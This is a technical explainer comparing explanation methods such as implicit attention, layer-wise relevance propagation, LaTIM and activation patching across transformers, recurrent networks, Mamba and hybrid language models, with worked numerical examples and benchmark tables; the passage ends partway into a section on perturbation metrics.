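# Comparing explanations of transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models

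## The architectures, the explanation methods and what counts as a different mechanism

A language model predicts the next token of a text (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Explanation methods are procedures for working out how the model made a prediction, including which earlier tokens it depended on, what the numbers inside the network encode, and which parts of the network contributed to it. Most of these methods were developed for one architecture, the transformer. An architecture is the fixed design of a network's computation, as distinct from its size, training data and learned weights. Researchers have since applied the methods to recurrent networks, state-space models such as Mamba, and hybrid models that combine attention layers with recurrent ones. The explanations sometimes differ between architectures, but it is harder to tell whether this is because the architectures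 work differently inside or only because the methods, model sizes or training data differ.

The question matters because researchers developed and tested their tools for inspecting models mostly on transformers, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in their survey of those tools, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Meanwhile, in *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs*, Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues (2026) call hybrids the "leading paradigm" among the best models with downloadable weights, and name Kimi K3 and the Nemotron, Qwen and MiniMax families as examples.

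### How an earlier token reaches a later prediction

The modern architectures share a basic structure. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the running vector at that position, which researchers call the residual stream. Much of the computation processes each position separately. Only certain components move information between positions, and these components differ between architectures.

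In a transformer the crossing happens through attention. At every position $t$ an attention layer computes a query vector $q_t$, a key vector $k_t$ and a value vector $v_t$, and its output is a weighted sum of the values at the current and earlier positions:

$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts}\, v_s, \qquad a_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. Suppose a name stands at position 5 and the prediction at position 5,000 needs it. If the query at 5,000 matches the key at 5, the weight on position 5 is large and the layer copies the name's value vector across in one step. The 4,994 tokens in between compete for weight, but they never overwrite anything.

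A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent design from 1997, has no such lookup. It carries a cell state $c_t$ from token to token and edits it through gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old state survives, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate $g_t$ is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the state appears in the output $h_t$. The name at position 5 can influence position 5,000 only if some part of the state holds it for 4,995 steps. If the forget gate stays at 0.999, less than 1% of the original signal remains after those steps, compared with about 61% at 0.9999. The gates also depend on the previous output $h_{t-1}$, so training has to process each text one token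 at a time.

Mamba belongs to the state-space models (SSMs), which carry the past in a fixed-size state and update it by a linear recurrence. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, apply the recurrence separately to each channel, that is, to each entry of the layer's internal vector. With $x_t$ for the channel's input and $h_t$ for its state, a short list of numbers, the layer computes

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

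$A_t$ controls how much of the old state the layer keeps, $B_t$ how the current input enters the state, and $C_t$ what the layer reads out. Earlier state-space models used the same three matrices at every position, so they could not keep one token and skip the next based on content. Gu and Dao made the matrices depend on the input, which they call selection. $B_t$ and $C_t$ are linear functions of the current input, while $A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$, where the learned matrix $A$ is fixed and the step size $\Delta_t$ depends on the input. Since $A$ is negative in the standard set-up, a large step size erases the old state and writes in the current input, while a step size near zero skips the token by leaving the state almost unchanged.

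This is close to what an LSTM's gates do, and the resemblance is exact in a special case. Gu and Dao prove that when the state is a single number, with $A=-1$ and $B=1$, the recurrence becomes

$$h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t x_t, \qquad g_t = \sigma(\text{Linear}(x_t))$$

with $\sigma$ the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gate here depends on the layer's current input and not on the previous state. That small difference keeps the recurrence linear in $h$ and lets training handle many positions in parallel.

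A Mamba layer has two more parts that matter for explanations. Before the recurrence, a short convolution mixes each token with the few just before it, usually in a window of four tokens. After the recurrence, an output gate multiplies the result by a function of the current token. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, count the convolution and the selective recurrence as Mamba's two routes between token positions. The output gate doesn't move information between positions, but Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, show that its multiplication causes problems for methods that pass scores backwards through the network. The later Mamba-2 keeps the same order of operations. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes the Mamba-2 layer as a local memory, then a state update with a decay factor between 0 and 1, then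 a readout that the input modulates.

A hybrid model stacks attention layers and recurrent layers. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid of the same name to compare with the transformer Olmo 3. It repeats a block of three recurrent layers and one attention layer. The recurrent layers are Gated DeltaNet layers, whose state is a matrix of associations between key vectors and value vectors. Each update fades the whole matrix, partly erases whatever it held under the current key, and writes the new value. Many researchers call such layers linear attention, because attention without its exponential weighting reduces to a recurrence of this general kind.

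Other hybrids use other layouts. According to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3.5 has the same three-to-one pattern, Nemotron-H gives Mamba-2 and attention separate layers, and Zamba2 reuses shared attention modules at several depths. One of the Granite models that Bandarkar and colleagues study has only four attention layers out of forty. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) describes another branch of hybrids, which replaces full attention with sliding-window attention that covers only the most recent tokens (2,048 in that paper's own experiments). In a hybrid with full attention, the name at position 5 can therefore reach position 5,000 either by persisting in a recurrent state or through one of the few attention layers. With a 2,048-token window, no single attention layer reaches back that far.

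### The memory trade-off

To make attention's lookup possible, a transformer has to keep the key and value vectors of every earlier token. This store, the KV cache, grows with the text. A recurrent state stays the same size however long the text gets. Merrill and colleagues give the size of the store per layer for a text of 32,000 tokens:

| Layer type | Memory per layer | If the text grows |
|---|---|---|
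| Full attention, 32 key-value heads | 512 MiB | grows in proportion |
| Full attention, 8 key-value heads shared among queries | 128 MiB | grows in proportion |
| Sliding-window attention, 4,096 tokens | 16 MiB | stays the same |
| Gated DeltaNet | about 1 MiB | stays the same |

By those figures, the store of the largest attention layer becomes larger than the recurrent state after about 67 tokens, or a sentence or two. The recurrent layer has to fit everything it retains from the other 32,000 tokens into that same amount of space.

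Gu and Dao explain the trade-off between effectiveness and efficiency in terms of compression. Attention is both effective and inefficient because it does not compress the context at all. A recurrent model is more efficient, but it is only as effective as its state is at holding what later predictions need. Merrill and colleagues attribute recurrent models' trouble with copying and recall to their bounded state. But they also point out that some recurrent layers can express step-by-step state-tracking tasks that transformers cannot robustly represent.

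This difference in storage does not determine how a trained model uses distant context. A transformer may keep a distant token for 30,000 steps and give it no weight, while a recurrent model may drop nearly everything but still retain the one name that matters. Explanation methods are therefore needed to test how a given model uses distant context.

### Four families of explanation method

*Attribution* gives each input token a score for its contribution to a particular output. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, for example, compared several attribution methods on a film review that Mamba had classified as negative. All of the methods gave "disgusting" a positive score. Their own method, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), concentrated the scores on "so" and "disgusting". LRP passes the output score backwards through the layers while aiming to keep its total unchanged. Other attribution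 methods for Mamba start from implicit attention, the token-to-token weights obtained by writing the recurrence as a sum over past inputs.

*Comparison of internal features* tests whether two models represent the same things. A feature is a pattern in a model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output) that corresponds to some property of the text. To extract features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary. They then look for matching entries in another model's dictionary. A coarser method measures whether two sets of activations have the same geometry, without using a dictionary. Bandarkar and colleagues apply this method to translations of the same sentence, layer by layer. They treat the attention or recurrent component as a black box because its design varies so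 much from model to model.

*Reading and steering of activations* tests what information is available inside a model and whether altering it changes the model's behaviour. A probe is a simple classifier, often linear, that reads activations to predict some property. A steering vector is added to activations to change behaviour. Paulo and colleagues computed one by subtracting the average activation on examples without a behaviour from the average on examples with it, then added it to the residual stream while the model ran. They also computed steering vectors for the recurrent states of Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent language model. Transformers have no counterpart to these states. The tuned lens, which trains a small transformation per layer to turn intermediate activations into next-token predictions, carried over with little change because it needs only the residual stream that modern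 recurrent models share with transformers.

*Activation patching*, which some papers call an interchange intervention, replaces an activation inside the model with the corresponding one from a run on another input, to test whether the output depends on it. It supports a stronger claim than a probe does, because an activation can contain information that has no further effect. In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) studied twelve models, some transformers and some hybrids, and followed a name that each model had to work out before it could answer. At a certain layer the name's effect on the answer fell, in some hybrids to nothing, but a linear probe could still read the name from the activations afterwards in all twelve models. A study that used only probes would have located the name correctly but overestimated its effect on the answer.

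### Four senses of "a different mechanism"

A mechanism is the set of internal steps by which a model produces a behaviour, together with the components that carry out those steps. Barez and colleagues stress that two models with the same outputs may run very different computations, but "different" can mean at least four things here.

Two models may rely on different *input tokens*. For example, one may classify a review as negative because of the word "disgusting", and another because of the one-star rating at the end.

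Two models may represent different *features*. For example, both may rely on the word "disgusting", but one has a feature specific to disgust while the other has only a general feature for negative opinion.

Two models may run different *algorithms*. Kale and colleagues use a puzzle that can be solved in two ways: the ball belongs to Alice, Alice is in the garden, where is the ball? After finding that Alice owns the ball, a model can find the garden either by searching for her name or by going to the row of the prompt that contains the relevant fact. Both strategies give the same answer unless an experimenter places Alice's fact in a different row.

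Different architectures may run the same algorithm in different components. For example, either an attention layer or a short convolution can copy information from the previous token.

Mamba has no attention, so any step that a transformer carries out in an attention layer must happen in a different component in Mamba. Reporting that the two architectures use different components for such a step only restates their designs. They may also differ in the tokens, the features or the algorithm they use, and finding agreement on one of these does not show whether they agree on the others.

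### A worked example: "A 2 C 3 F 9 C ?"

In an associative recall task, the input lists key-value pairs and then repeats one key, and the model must predict the value paired with that key. *State Space Models are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection* (2024) formally defines the input as $k_1 v_1 \dots k_V v_V\, q$, where the keys are all different, keys and values come from separate sets of words, and $q$ equals one of the keys. These keys and values are tokens in the text, not the key and value vectors of attention. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, give the example "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", where the answer is 3.

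In the first layer of a two-layer transformer, position 4 attends to the previous position and copies the identity of C into the vector for 3. That vector now encodes both "3" and "C came just before". In the second layer, the query at position 7, computed from the repeated C, matches "C came just before", and attention copies the 3 into the prediction. This procedure, called induction, stores each key at the position of its value and looks the key up when it recurs.

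A Mamba model can do all of this in a single layer. At position 5, where the token is F, a short convolution with a window of four tokens combines 2, C, 3 and F, and the recurrence writes the result into the state. At position 7, the readout, which is computed from the repeated C, retrieves the 3. No vector at position 4 has to hold the pair C and 3 for a second layer to read.

Both models answer 3. An ideal attribution method, one that never errs about what the output depended on, would give high scores in each model to the pair "C 3" and to the repeated C, and scores near zero to A, 2 and 9. F would also score near zero, because the blend forms at its position but the answer does not depend on which key is there. The scores match because both answers depend on the same tokens. A score for an input token shows where information entered the model but not which positions it passed through,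 so a more accurate attribution would not tell the models apart. Barez and colleagues note that the same scoring can be applied to activations in the middle of the network, but that is already a step towards studying the mechanism directly.

Activation patching separates the two models. Replace the first C with a key that occurs nowhere else, giving "A 2 D 3 F 9 C". The repeated C now has no partner and the probability of 3 collapses. Next, copy a single activation from the run on the original text into the run on the damaged text, at the input to the second layer, and check whether the 3 comes back:

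| Activation restored at | Two-layer transformer | Mamba model that recalls in its first layer |
|---|---|---|
| position 3, the damaged key | no recovery | no recovery |
| position 4, the value 3 | recovers | no recovery |
| position 7, the repeated C | no recovery | recovers |

In the transformer, position 4 holds the link between C and 3 for the second layer to use. In the Mamba model, the first layer completes the task and puts the answer at position 7. Arora and colleagues trained small models on the task and ran this test on them. They found the left-hand pattern in attention models and the right-hand one in most of their Mamba models.

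Whether this amounts to a different algorithm is less obvious than the table suggests. Arora and colleagues at first call Mamba's procedure direct retrieval, in contrast to induction. They then patch inside the layer and find that the short convolution associates each key with its value, usually at the next key rather than at the value, before the recurrence retrieves it. Because association and retrieval are separate stages, they conclude that Mamba does perform induction. Under the stricter definition, in which the key is stored at the value's position, it does not. Neither definition is wrong, and the answer depends on which one is used. Barez and colleagues observe that the level at which researchers describe a mechanism is partly a subjective choice.

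Based, a third architecture in the same experiments, alternates short convolutions with linear attention. Like the transformer, it stores the key at the value's position, but it does so with a convolution. Based and the transformer therefore run the same algorithm in different components, under either definition of induction. Mamba's components also differ from the transformer's, but the two share an algorithm only if it is described loosely enough to ignore where the association is stored.

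## How attribution methods are adapted to state-space models

Many attribution methods start from the attention weights that a transformer computes in every layer. Mamba doesn't compute attention weights, so researchers who want token scores for it either derive equivalent weights from its recurrence or pass the output score backwards through the layers. Either way, they have to decide how to divide credit between the tokens that supply content and the tokens that set Mamba's gates.

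### Attention weights from a recurrence

The derivation starts from Mamba's two equations, $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$ and $y_t = C_t h_t$, with an empty state before the first token. After one token the state is $B_1x_1$. After two it is $A_2B_1x_1 + B_2x_2$, because the second step multiplies whatever the state already holds by $A_2$. Repeating the substitution up to position $i$ gives

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = C_i \left(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i} A_k\right) B_j$$

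This has the same form as attention's weighted sum of values, with $\alpha_{ij}$ as the weight of token $j$ on output $i$. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) introduced this reading of Mamba, and later papers call the weights implicit attention. Because of the product, every token after $j$ can shrink token $j$'s weight. The rewriting is exact because Mamba first computes the three matrices from the input, and the recurrence is linear once their values are fixed.

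As an example, take a channel whose state is a single number, set $B$ and $C$ to 1 throughout, and let $A_2$, $A_3$ and $A_4$ be 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. The weights on output 4 are then:

| Token | Product of the later $A_k$ | Weight on output 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.162 |
| 2 | 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | (none) | 1 |

When token 3 arrives, the low value of $A_3$ cuts the weights of tokens 1 and 2 by four fifths, and this channel cannot restore them at position 4. In an attention layer, the query at position 4 could still put nearly all of its weight on token 1. Ali and colleagues show that, after a small simplification of the step size, each Mamba weight splits into a factor from token $i$ that resembles a query, a factor from token $j$ that resembles a key, and a third factor, with no counterpart in attention, that accumulates over the tokens after $j$.

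Unlike softmax attention weights, these weights can also be negative, because $B_j$ and $C_i$ are linear functions of the input and can take either sign. They also need not sum to one. The four weights above sum to 2.242, and raising one does not lower the others. In the conference version of *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2025), Ali, Zimerman and Wolf call the layer a variant of causal linear attention, where they had written "causal self-attention" in the preprint. The newer label fits better because the weights never pass through a softmax.

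Mamba also has a separate table for every channel, whereas a transformer has one per attention head. Ali and colleagues compare a small vision Mamba that has 384 channels with a similar transformer that has three heads. *LATIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) mentions a 370-million-parameter Mamba with 48 layers and a width of 1,024. At one table per channel in each layer, that model produces about 49,000 tables for a single text. Nobody can inspect that many by eye, so every practical method has to merge them.

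Merging can hide these differences. Ali and colleagues took the absolute value of Mamba's weights and rescaled them, which removed the signs and the unequal totals. They then plotted Mamba's tables beside those of Pythia-160M, a transformer of similar size. The two looked alike, with links between distant tokens appearing mostly in the deeper layers.

Ali and colleagues adapted two transformer methods to turn the tables into one score per token. Attention rollout averages the tables within each layer over channels, which lets a positive weight in one channel cancel a negative weight in another. It then adds an identity matrix to represent the residual stream and multiplies the results across layers. The second method, Mamba-Attribution (MambaAttr), also multiplies each averaged table by a gradient, which measures how much the score of the chosen class depends on that layer's output, and then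 drops the negative entries. Rollout produces the same map for every class, while MambaAttr produces a map for a particular class.

### Whether attention weights explain anything

Using attention weights as explanations faces a standing objection, stated in the title of Jain and Wallace's 2019 paper on earlier attention models, *Attention is not Explanation*. An attention weight measures how much of one position's vector enters another position, but by the middle of the network that vector already contains information from many other tokens. A large weight on a very short vector also changes little, and later layers may not use the information it passes on. Pitorro and Treviso accept that weights alone can mislead about a model's decisions, but point out that the weights have remained useful in applications such as machine translation. Ali and colleagues also accept the objection, and treat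 the tables as inputs to attribution methods, to be judged by how well those methods perform.

The four-token example shows Mamba's version of the problem. Suppose all four inputs equal 1, so that output 4 is 2.242, of which token 3 supplies 0.9. If token 3 is replaced with a token that writes nothing and leaves $A_3$ at 0.9, the weights of tokens 1 and 2 rise to 0.729 and 0.81, and the output rises to 2.539. Token 3 therefore *lowered* the output by 0.297 overall. Its implicit attention weight in the table is still large and positive because it includes only what token 3 wrote into the state, not what it erased.

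Transformers have this problem too, since an extra token with a strong key takes weight from all the others. But erasure is central to how Mamba selects what to keep, so the omission may be more serious there. Finding out how often the omission changes the ranking of tokens in a trained model requires experiments that remove tokens and measure the effect, because this can't be derived from the algebra.

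### Adding the convolution and the gate

The first version of implicit attention covers only the recurrence. It leaves out the short convolution before the recurrence, the activation function between them and the output gate afterwards. Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2025), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, fold these parts into one table per channel. They rely on the fact that multiplying each position by its own number is the same as multiplying by a diagonal matrix, even if those numbers depend on the input. For Mamba the result is

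$$y = H x, \qquad H = W\, \alpha\, Z\, M$$

The rightmost matrix, $M$, applies the convolution, and its rows are shifted copies of the filter. To its left, $Z$ applies the activation function. In Mamba this is $\text{SiLU}(x) = x \cdot \sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, so the diagonal of $Z$ holds the sigmoid values. Next are $\alpha$, the table from the recurrence, and $W$, which holds the gate values. Mamba-2 normalises its output after the gate, and Zimerman and colleagues represent this with another diagonal matrix on the left.

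The extra factors can change the weights a lot. In the four-token example, we can ignore the activation and assume that the convolution averages each token with the one before it. Token 2 then enters the recurrence twice, once at its own position and once at position 3, after the erasure. Its weight on output 4 rises from 0.18 to 0.54 (half of 0.18 plus half of 0.9), while token 4's weight drops from 1 to 0.5. If the gate at position 4 is 0.1, all the weights on output 4 shrink by a factor of ten, which a table built from the recurrence alone would not show.

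The same procedure works for other recurrent layers if the recurrence is linear once the gate values are fixed. Griffin, which combines a gated linear recurrence with local attention, has a recurrent layer that unrolls almost exactly as Mamba's does. RWKV's central operation is already a weighted average of past values, with weights that fade with distance. Before the output gate is applied, these weights are positive and sum to one, so they are closer to softmax attention weights than Mamba's are. For simplicity, Zimerman and colleagues leave out a small part of RWKV that blends each value with the previous token's. The procedure doesn't work for an LSTM because its new content at each step depends on the previous output through a nonlinear function, so even with frozen gates the cell state is not a weighted sum of the inputs.

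Zimerman and colleagues tested what each part contributes on a vision Mamba. They turned the attribution map for an image into an outline of the main object and compared it with an outline drawn in advance. Then they repeated the test with parts of the formula removed:

| Parts included in the table | Pixels classified correctly | Overlap with the true outlines (mean IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.60% | 62.51% |
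| All except the activation | 79.32% | 62.41% |
| All except the gate | 75.11% | 55.78% |
| Recurrence only | 72.39% | 53.19% |
| All except the convolution | 70.01% | 50.64% |
| All except the recurrence | 42.99% | 26.01% |

The convolution matters more than the gate here. A table that includes the gate but not the convolution does worse than the recurrence alone, so adding parts of the layer one at a time does not always improve the result.

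They also ran perturbation tests, which remove or add parts of the input in order of their scores. When they masked the highest-scoring pixels first, the area under the accuracy curve fell from 16.6 with the older tables to 11.4 with the new ones, where lower is better. When they masked the lowest-scoring pixels first, it rose from 39.6 to 51.3, where higher is better. The gains on text were smaller. On a set of science questions, adding the most relevant words first gave a score of 0.934, up from 0.915, for a 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba, and 0.939, up from 0.918, for a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba.

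### LaTIM: a vector for each pair of tokens

Even the fuller tables hold only one number per channel for each pair of tokens, while a layer's output is a vector that mixes all the channels. Pitorro and Treviso's LaTIM computes the vector that token $j$ contributes to output $i$, after the gate and the final projection. Similar decompositions already existed for transformers. They partly answer the objection to attention weights because they also account for the length of the vector being weighted, and a large weight on a short vector can produce a small contribution.

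The SiLU activation between the convolution and the recurrence makes attribution difficult because it acts on the sum of several tokens' contributions, and the SiLU of a sum is not the sum of the SiLUs. If two tokens contribute 1 each, the SiLU of the total is 1.762, whereas applying SiLU to each part gives 0.731 twice, or 1.462. Pitorro and Treviso apply it to each part anyway, which they found gave a lower error in every layer than the Taylor approximations they tried. The error still grows with depth, from 0.21 in the first third of a 48-layer Mamba-2 to 0.57 in the last third. Zimerman and colleagues' diagonal matrix avoids the discrepancy by holding the sigmoid of the total fixed, so that each token in the example gets 0.881. These shares add up exactly to the SiLU of the total, but the method again treats a quantity as given, here the sigmoid, when the tokens jointly determine it.

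Pitorro and Treviso also offer an exact version, which requires removing the activation from the model and retraining it. On German-to-English translation, the altered model had a quality score of 83.3, compared with 83.4 for the original. Word alignments taken from its explanations had an error of 0.46, compared with 0.47. So the approximation seems to reduce accuracy only slightly on this task. The exact version only works on models retrained this way, which excludes nearly every Mamba model now in use.

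LaTIM has three ways to turn a contribution vector into a score. The simplest takes the vector's length. The second, ALTI, measures how much subtracting the contribution shrinks the layer's output. The third, ALTI-Logit, measures how much the contribution raises the logit of the predicted token, and sums this over the layers. Only the third is an attribution in the full sense, because it concerns the final output, while the first two measure how much positions contribute to one another within a layer.

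### Layer-wise relevance propagation and conservation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the score of the predicted class as an amount of relevance and divides it among each layer's inputs in turn, from the last layer back to the tokens. It does not require a table of token pairs. Every layer must keep the total relevance unchanged, a requirement called conservation. If a layer doubles the total, the tokens that passed through it get inflated scores.

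A basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is the same as gradient times input, which multiplies each input by the rate at which the output changes with it. For a linear function, the resulting attributions sum to the output, a property called conservation. For example, if $f = 2a + 3b$, $a = 1$ and $b = 4$, the attributions are 2 and 12, and the output is 14. Conservation fails when inputs multiply each other. If the output is proportional to the square of the input, gradient times input gives twice the output, and if it is proportional to the cube, it gives three times the output. Mamba multiplies input-dependent quantities in several places. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues identify three components that break conservation, and MambaLRP restores it in each by treating some quantity as a constant during the backward pass.

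At $x = 1$, the SiLU activation outputs 0.731, but gradient times input gives 0.928 because the gradient also includes the change in the sigmoid. MambaLRP holds the sigmoid fixed, which makes the function linear with slope 0.731, so the relevance passes through unchanged.

In Mamba, the parameters $B$ and $C$ depend on the input. For a one-token text where both equal the input $x$, the output is $C \cdot B \cdot x = x^3$. At $x = 2$ the output is 8, but gradient times input gives 24. MambaLRP fixes the parameters at the values they took for this text, here $B = C = 2$, so the output becomes $4x$ and the relevance is 8. For the backward pass, this makes Mamba an ordinary state-space model with fixed matrices at each position.

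For a single recurrent layer, the second repair gives token $j$ a relevance of $\alpha_{ij}x_j$ for output $i$, the implicit attention weight times the input. LRP therefore misses erasure, just as the tables do. In the four-token example, it would also give token 3 a score of +0.9.

*The output gate.* Write $z_A$ for the recurrence's output and $z_B$ for the gate that multiplies it. Let $z_A = 2x$ and $z_B = 3x$ at $x = 1$. The output is 6. As a function of $x$ it is $6x^2$, whose gradient at 1 is 12, so gradient times input gives 12. MambaLRP rewrites the product as

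$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}\, z_A z_B + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[z_A z_B]_{\text{constant}}$$

The value of $y$ is still 6, but only half of it now responds to the input. The gradient and the relevance both drop to 6, and each branch receives a relevance of 3.

Holding the gate fixed at 3 instead of halving also gives 6, and sends all of the relevance through the recurrence. The choice affects which tokens get credit, because the recurrence collects information from the whole text, whereas the gate depends only on the block's input at the current position. Under the half rule, half of the relevance that enters each gate stays at the current position, regardless of how the model used its memory. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues prefer the half rule because it follows the direction of the original gradient more closely. They did not test the remaining option, holding the recurrence's output fixed, because that would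 cut off the branch that carries distant context.

To run MambaLRP, one marks these quantities as constants in the software and runs an ordinary backward pass. On a 130-million-parameter Mamba, this took 0.43 seconds per text without specialised code. MambaAttr took 2.7 seconds, and integrated gradients took 22.8 because it repeats the gradient calculation at many points between a blank input and the real one. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also plotted total relevance against the output score. MambaLRP came close to satisfying conservation, while gradient times input violated it badly. They attribute MambaLRP's remaining discrepancy to the bias terms in the linear and convolution layers, which do not belong to any token.

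### Other architectures, other conventions

LRP rules for LSTMs and transformers existed before Mamba, but they differ in how they divide relevance between two values that are multiplied together. Arras and colleagues (2017) applied LRP to LSTM sentiment classifiers and gave all the relevance to the signal that a gate multiplies and none to the gate. They reasoned that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass, by determining how much of the signal got through. If a signal of 2 were multiplied by a gate of 3 (a real LSTM gate would stay below 1), the signal would get all 6 units of relevance.

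According to Ali and colleagues' summary, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) treat the softmax and normalisation layers in transformers as constants, so relevance travels only through the value vectors. A token therefore gets credit for the content that attention copied from it, but not for its influence on the attention weights. AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) divides relevance equally between the attention weights and the values, then passes the attention weights' half back through the softmax to the queries and keys.

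MambaLRP uses both kinds of convention. Inside the recurrence, it assigns no relevance to the control signals, as the LSTM rule and the 2022 transformer rule do. At the output gate, it assigns them half the relevance, as AttnLRP does. Conservation fixes only the total relevance, so it does not determine any of these choices about how to divide it.

Suppose that in both an LSTM and a Mamba model, the word "not" acts only by closing a gate on "good". A method that gives gates no relevance would score "not" near zero, while one that splits relevance equally between the gate and the signal it multiplies would give "not" a substantial score. If each model is explained with its usual LRP rules, the scores for "not" could differ even though both models treat the sentence the same way.

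### How well the methods do on Mamba itself

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the methods with a perturbation test. They ranked the tokens or image patches by attribution score and masked them step by step, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant. At each step they recorded the model's score for the class it had originally predicted. If the ranking is right, this score falls early in the first run and stays high for a long time in the second. Their measure is the area under the second run's curve minus the area under the first's, so a higher value is better and a random ranking scores about zero.

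| Method | ImageNet, vision Mamba | Medical biographies, Mamba-2.8B | Film reviews, Mamba-2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaLRP | 4.715 | 7.083 | 1.157 |
| MambaAttr | 2.676 | 5.326 | 0.341 |
| LRP with a rule for normalisation only | 2.548 | 5.305 | 0.820 |
| Attention rollout | 2.427 | 2.241 | 0.452 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.217 | 1.937 | 0.322 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy inputs) | 0.209 | −1.908 | −0.675 |
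| Gradient times input | −0.018 | −1.434 | −0.043 |
| Random ranking | −0.001 | −0.037 | 0.007 |

MambaLRP scores highest throughout, and gradient times input is no better than chance on images. On film reviews, SmoothGrad scored 1.377 for the 130-million-parameter Mamba, ahead of MambaAttr at 1.190, but −0.675 for the 2.8-billion-parameter one. A method that does well on a small model may therefore do worse than chance on a large model of the same architecture.

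The more informative experiment removes the repairs one at a time:

| Version of MambaLRP | Film reviews | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All three repairs | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Without the SiLU repair | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Without the gate repair | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Gate held fixed instead of halved | 1.577 | 3.592 |
| Without the parameter repair | 0.577 | 0.144 |

The method's performance depends almost entirely on treating the input-dependent parameters as constants. Without this step, its ImageNet score falls almost to that of a random ranking. Treating the parameters as constants ignores how tokens set them, so the method misses erasure, but including this effect through the raw gradient makes the explanations much worse.

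The two gate rows are harder to reconcile with the theory, because holding the gate fixed restores conservation but scores lower than leaving the gate unrepaired on both datasets. So conservation alone can't make an explanation faithful. The half rule has better experimental support than its rival, and that support comes from the perturbation test rather than from the axiom.

Some features of the comparison may slightly exaggerate MambaLRP's lead. For the vision model, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues chose the rule for convolution layers by comparing eight combinations on this same measure, though the gain over the default was small (4.715 against 4.684). For the language models, they wrote their own version of MambaAttr because no code was available. The measure also suits methods with signed scores. MambaLRP can rank tokens that count against the predicted class last, so masking from the bottom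 may at first raise the model's score. MambaAttr drops its negative entries, so it can't separate these tokens from irrelevant ones.

The rankings differ in other groups' tests. In Zimerman and colleagues' outline test, MambaLRP classified 71.2% of pixels correctly, behind the original MambaAttr at 74.7% and their own version at 79.6%. Maps score well on that test if they cover the whole object, but a classifier may not need all of it. If a model recognises an elephant by its tusks, a faithful map should concentrate on the tusks and will score poorly. I would give the perturbation results more weight as evidence of what the model used, but like nearly all the results here, they come from the group that designed the winning method.

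Pitorro and Treviso tested the methods on a copying task, where the tokens that should matter are known in advance. They trained 13-million-parameter models to repeat a string of 50 tokens and checked whether the scores linked each copied token to its source, allowing for a shift of one position. For the original Mamba, MambaLRP had an area under the curve of 0.40, below the chance level of 0.5, compared with 0.84 for the plain implicit attention table and 0.88 for LaTIM with vector lengths. For Mamba-2, to which they could not apply MambaLRP, LaTIM reached 0.98 and the table 0.79.

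The ranking changed again on translation. Pitorro and Treviso compared the scores with human word alignments of German and English sentences. In two sizes of the original Mamba, MambaLRP had errors of 0.50 and 0.47, far below the implicit attention table's 0.84 and 0.85. Its errors were also lower than the 0.68 and 0.69 of ALTI-Logit, the LaTIM variant that covers the whole model. LaTIM with vector lengths had slightly lower errors still, 0.46 and 0.44, but those figures come from its best layer, which gives it an advantage over whole-model methods.

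All of these figures rank methods on a given model, and Ali and colleagues warn against using such scores to call one model more explainable than another.

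## Whether attribution scores can be compared between architectures

Suppose a Mamba model and a transformer have the same size and training data, and a perturbation test scores the transformer's explanations at 0.7 and Mamba's at 0.5. The attribution method may describe the transformer better, or the gap could come from how the two models react to missing tokens, even if both explanations are perfect. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) found eleven studies at leading machine-learning venues that compare such scores across models, and they argue that this problem may have led all eleven to wrong conclusions.

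### The range of scores a model allows

The score in question is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), the average drop in a model's output as an experimenter removes tokens in order of attributed importance. For a text $x$ of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(x) - f(x^{(i)})\right]$$

where $f$ is the model's output and $x^{(i)}$ is the text without the first $i$ tokens in the order. Removing the highest-scoring tokens first gives comprehensiveness, for which higher is better. Removing the lowest-scoring tokens first gives sufficiency, for which lower is better.

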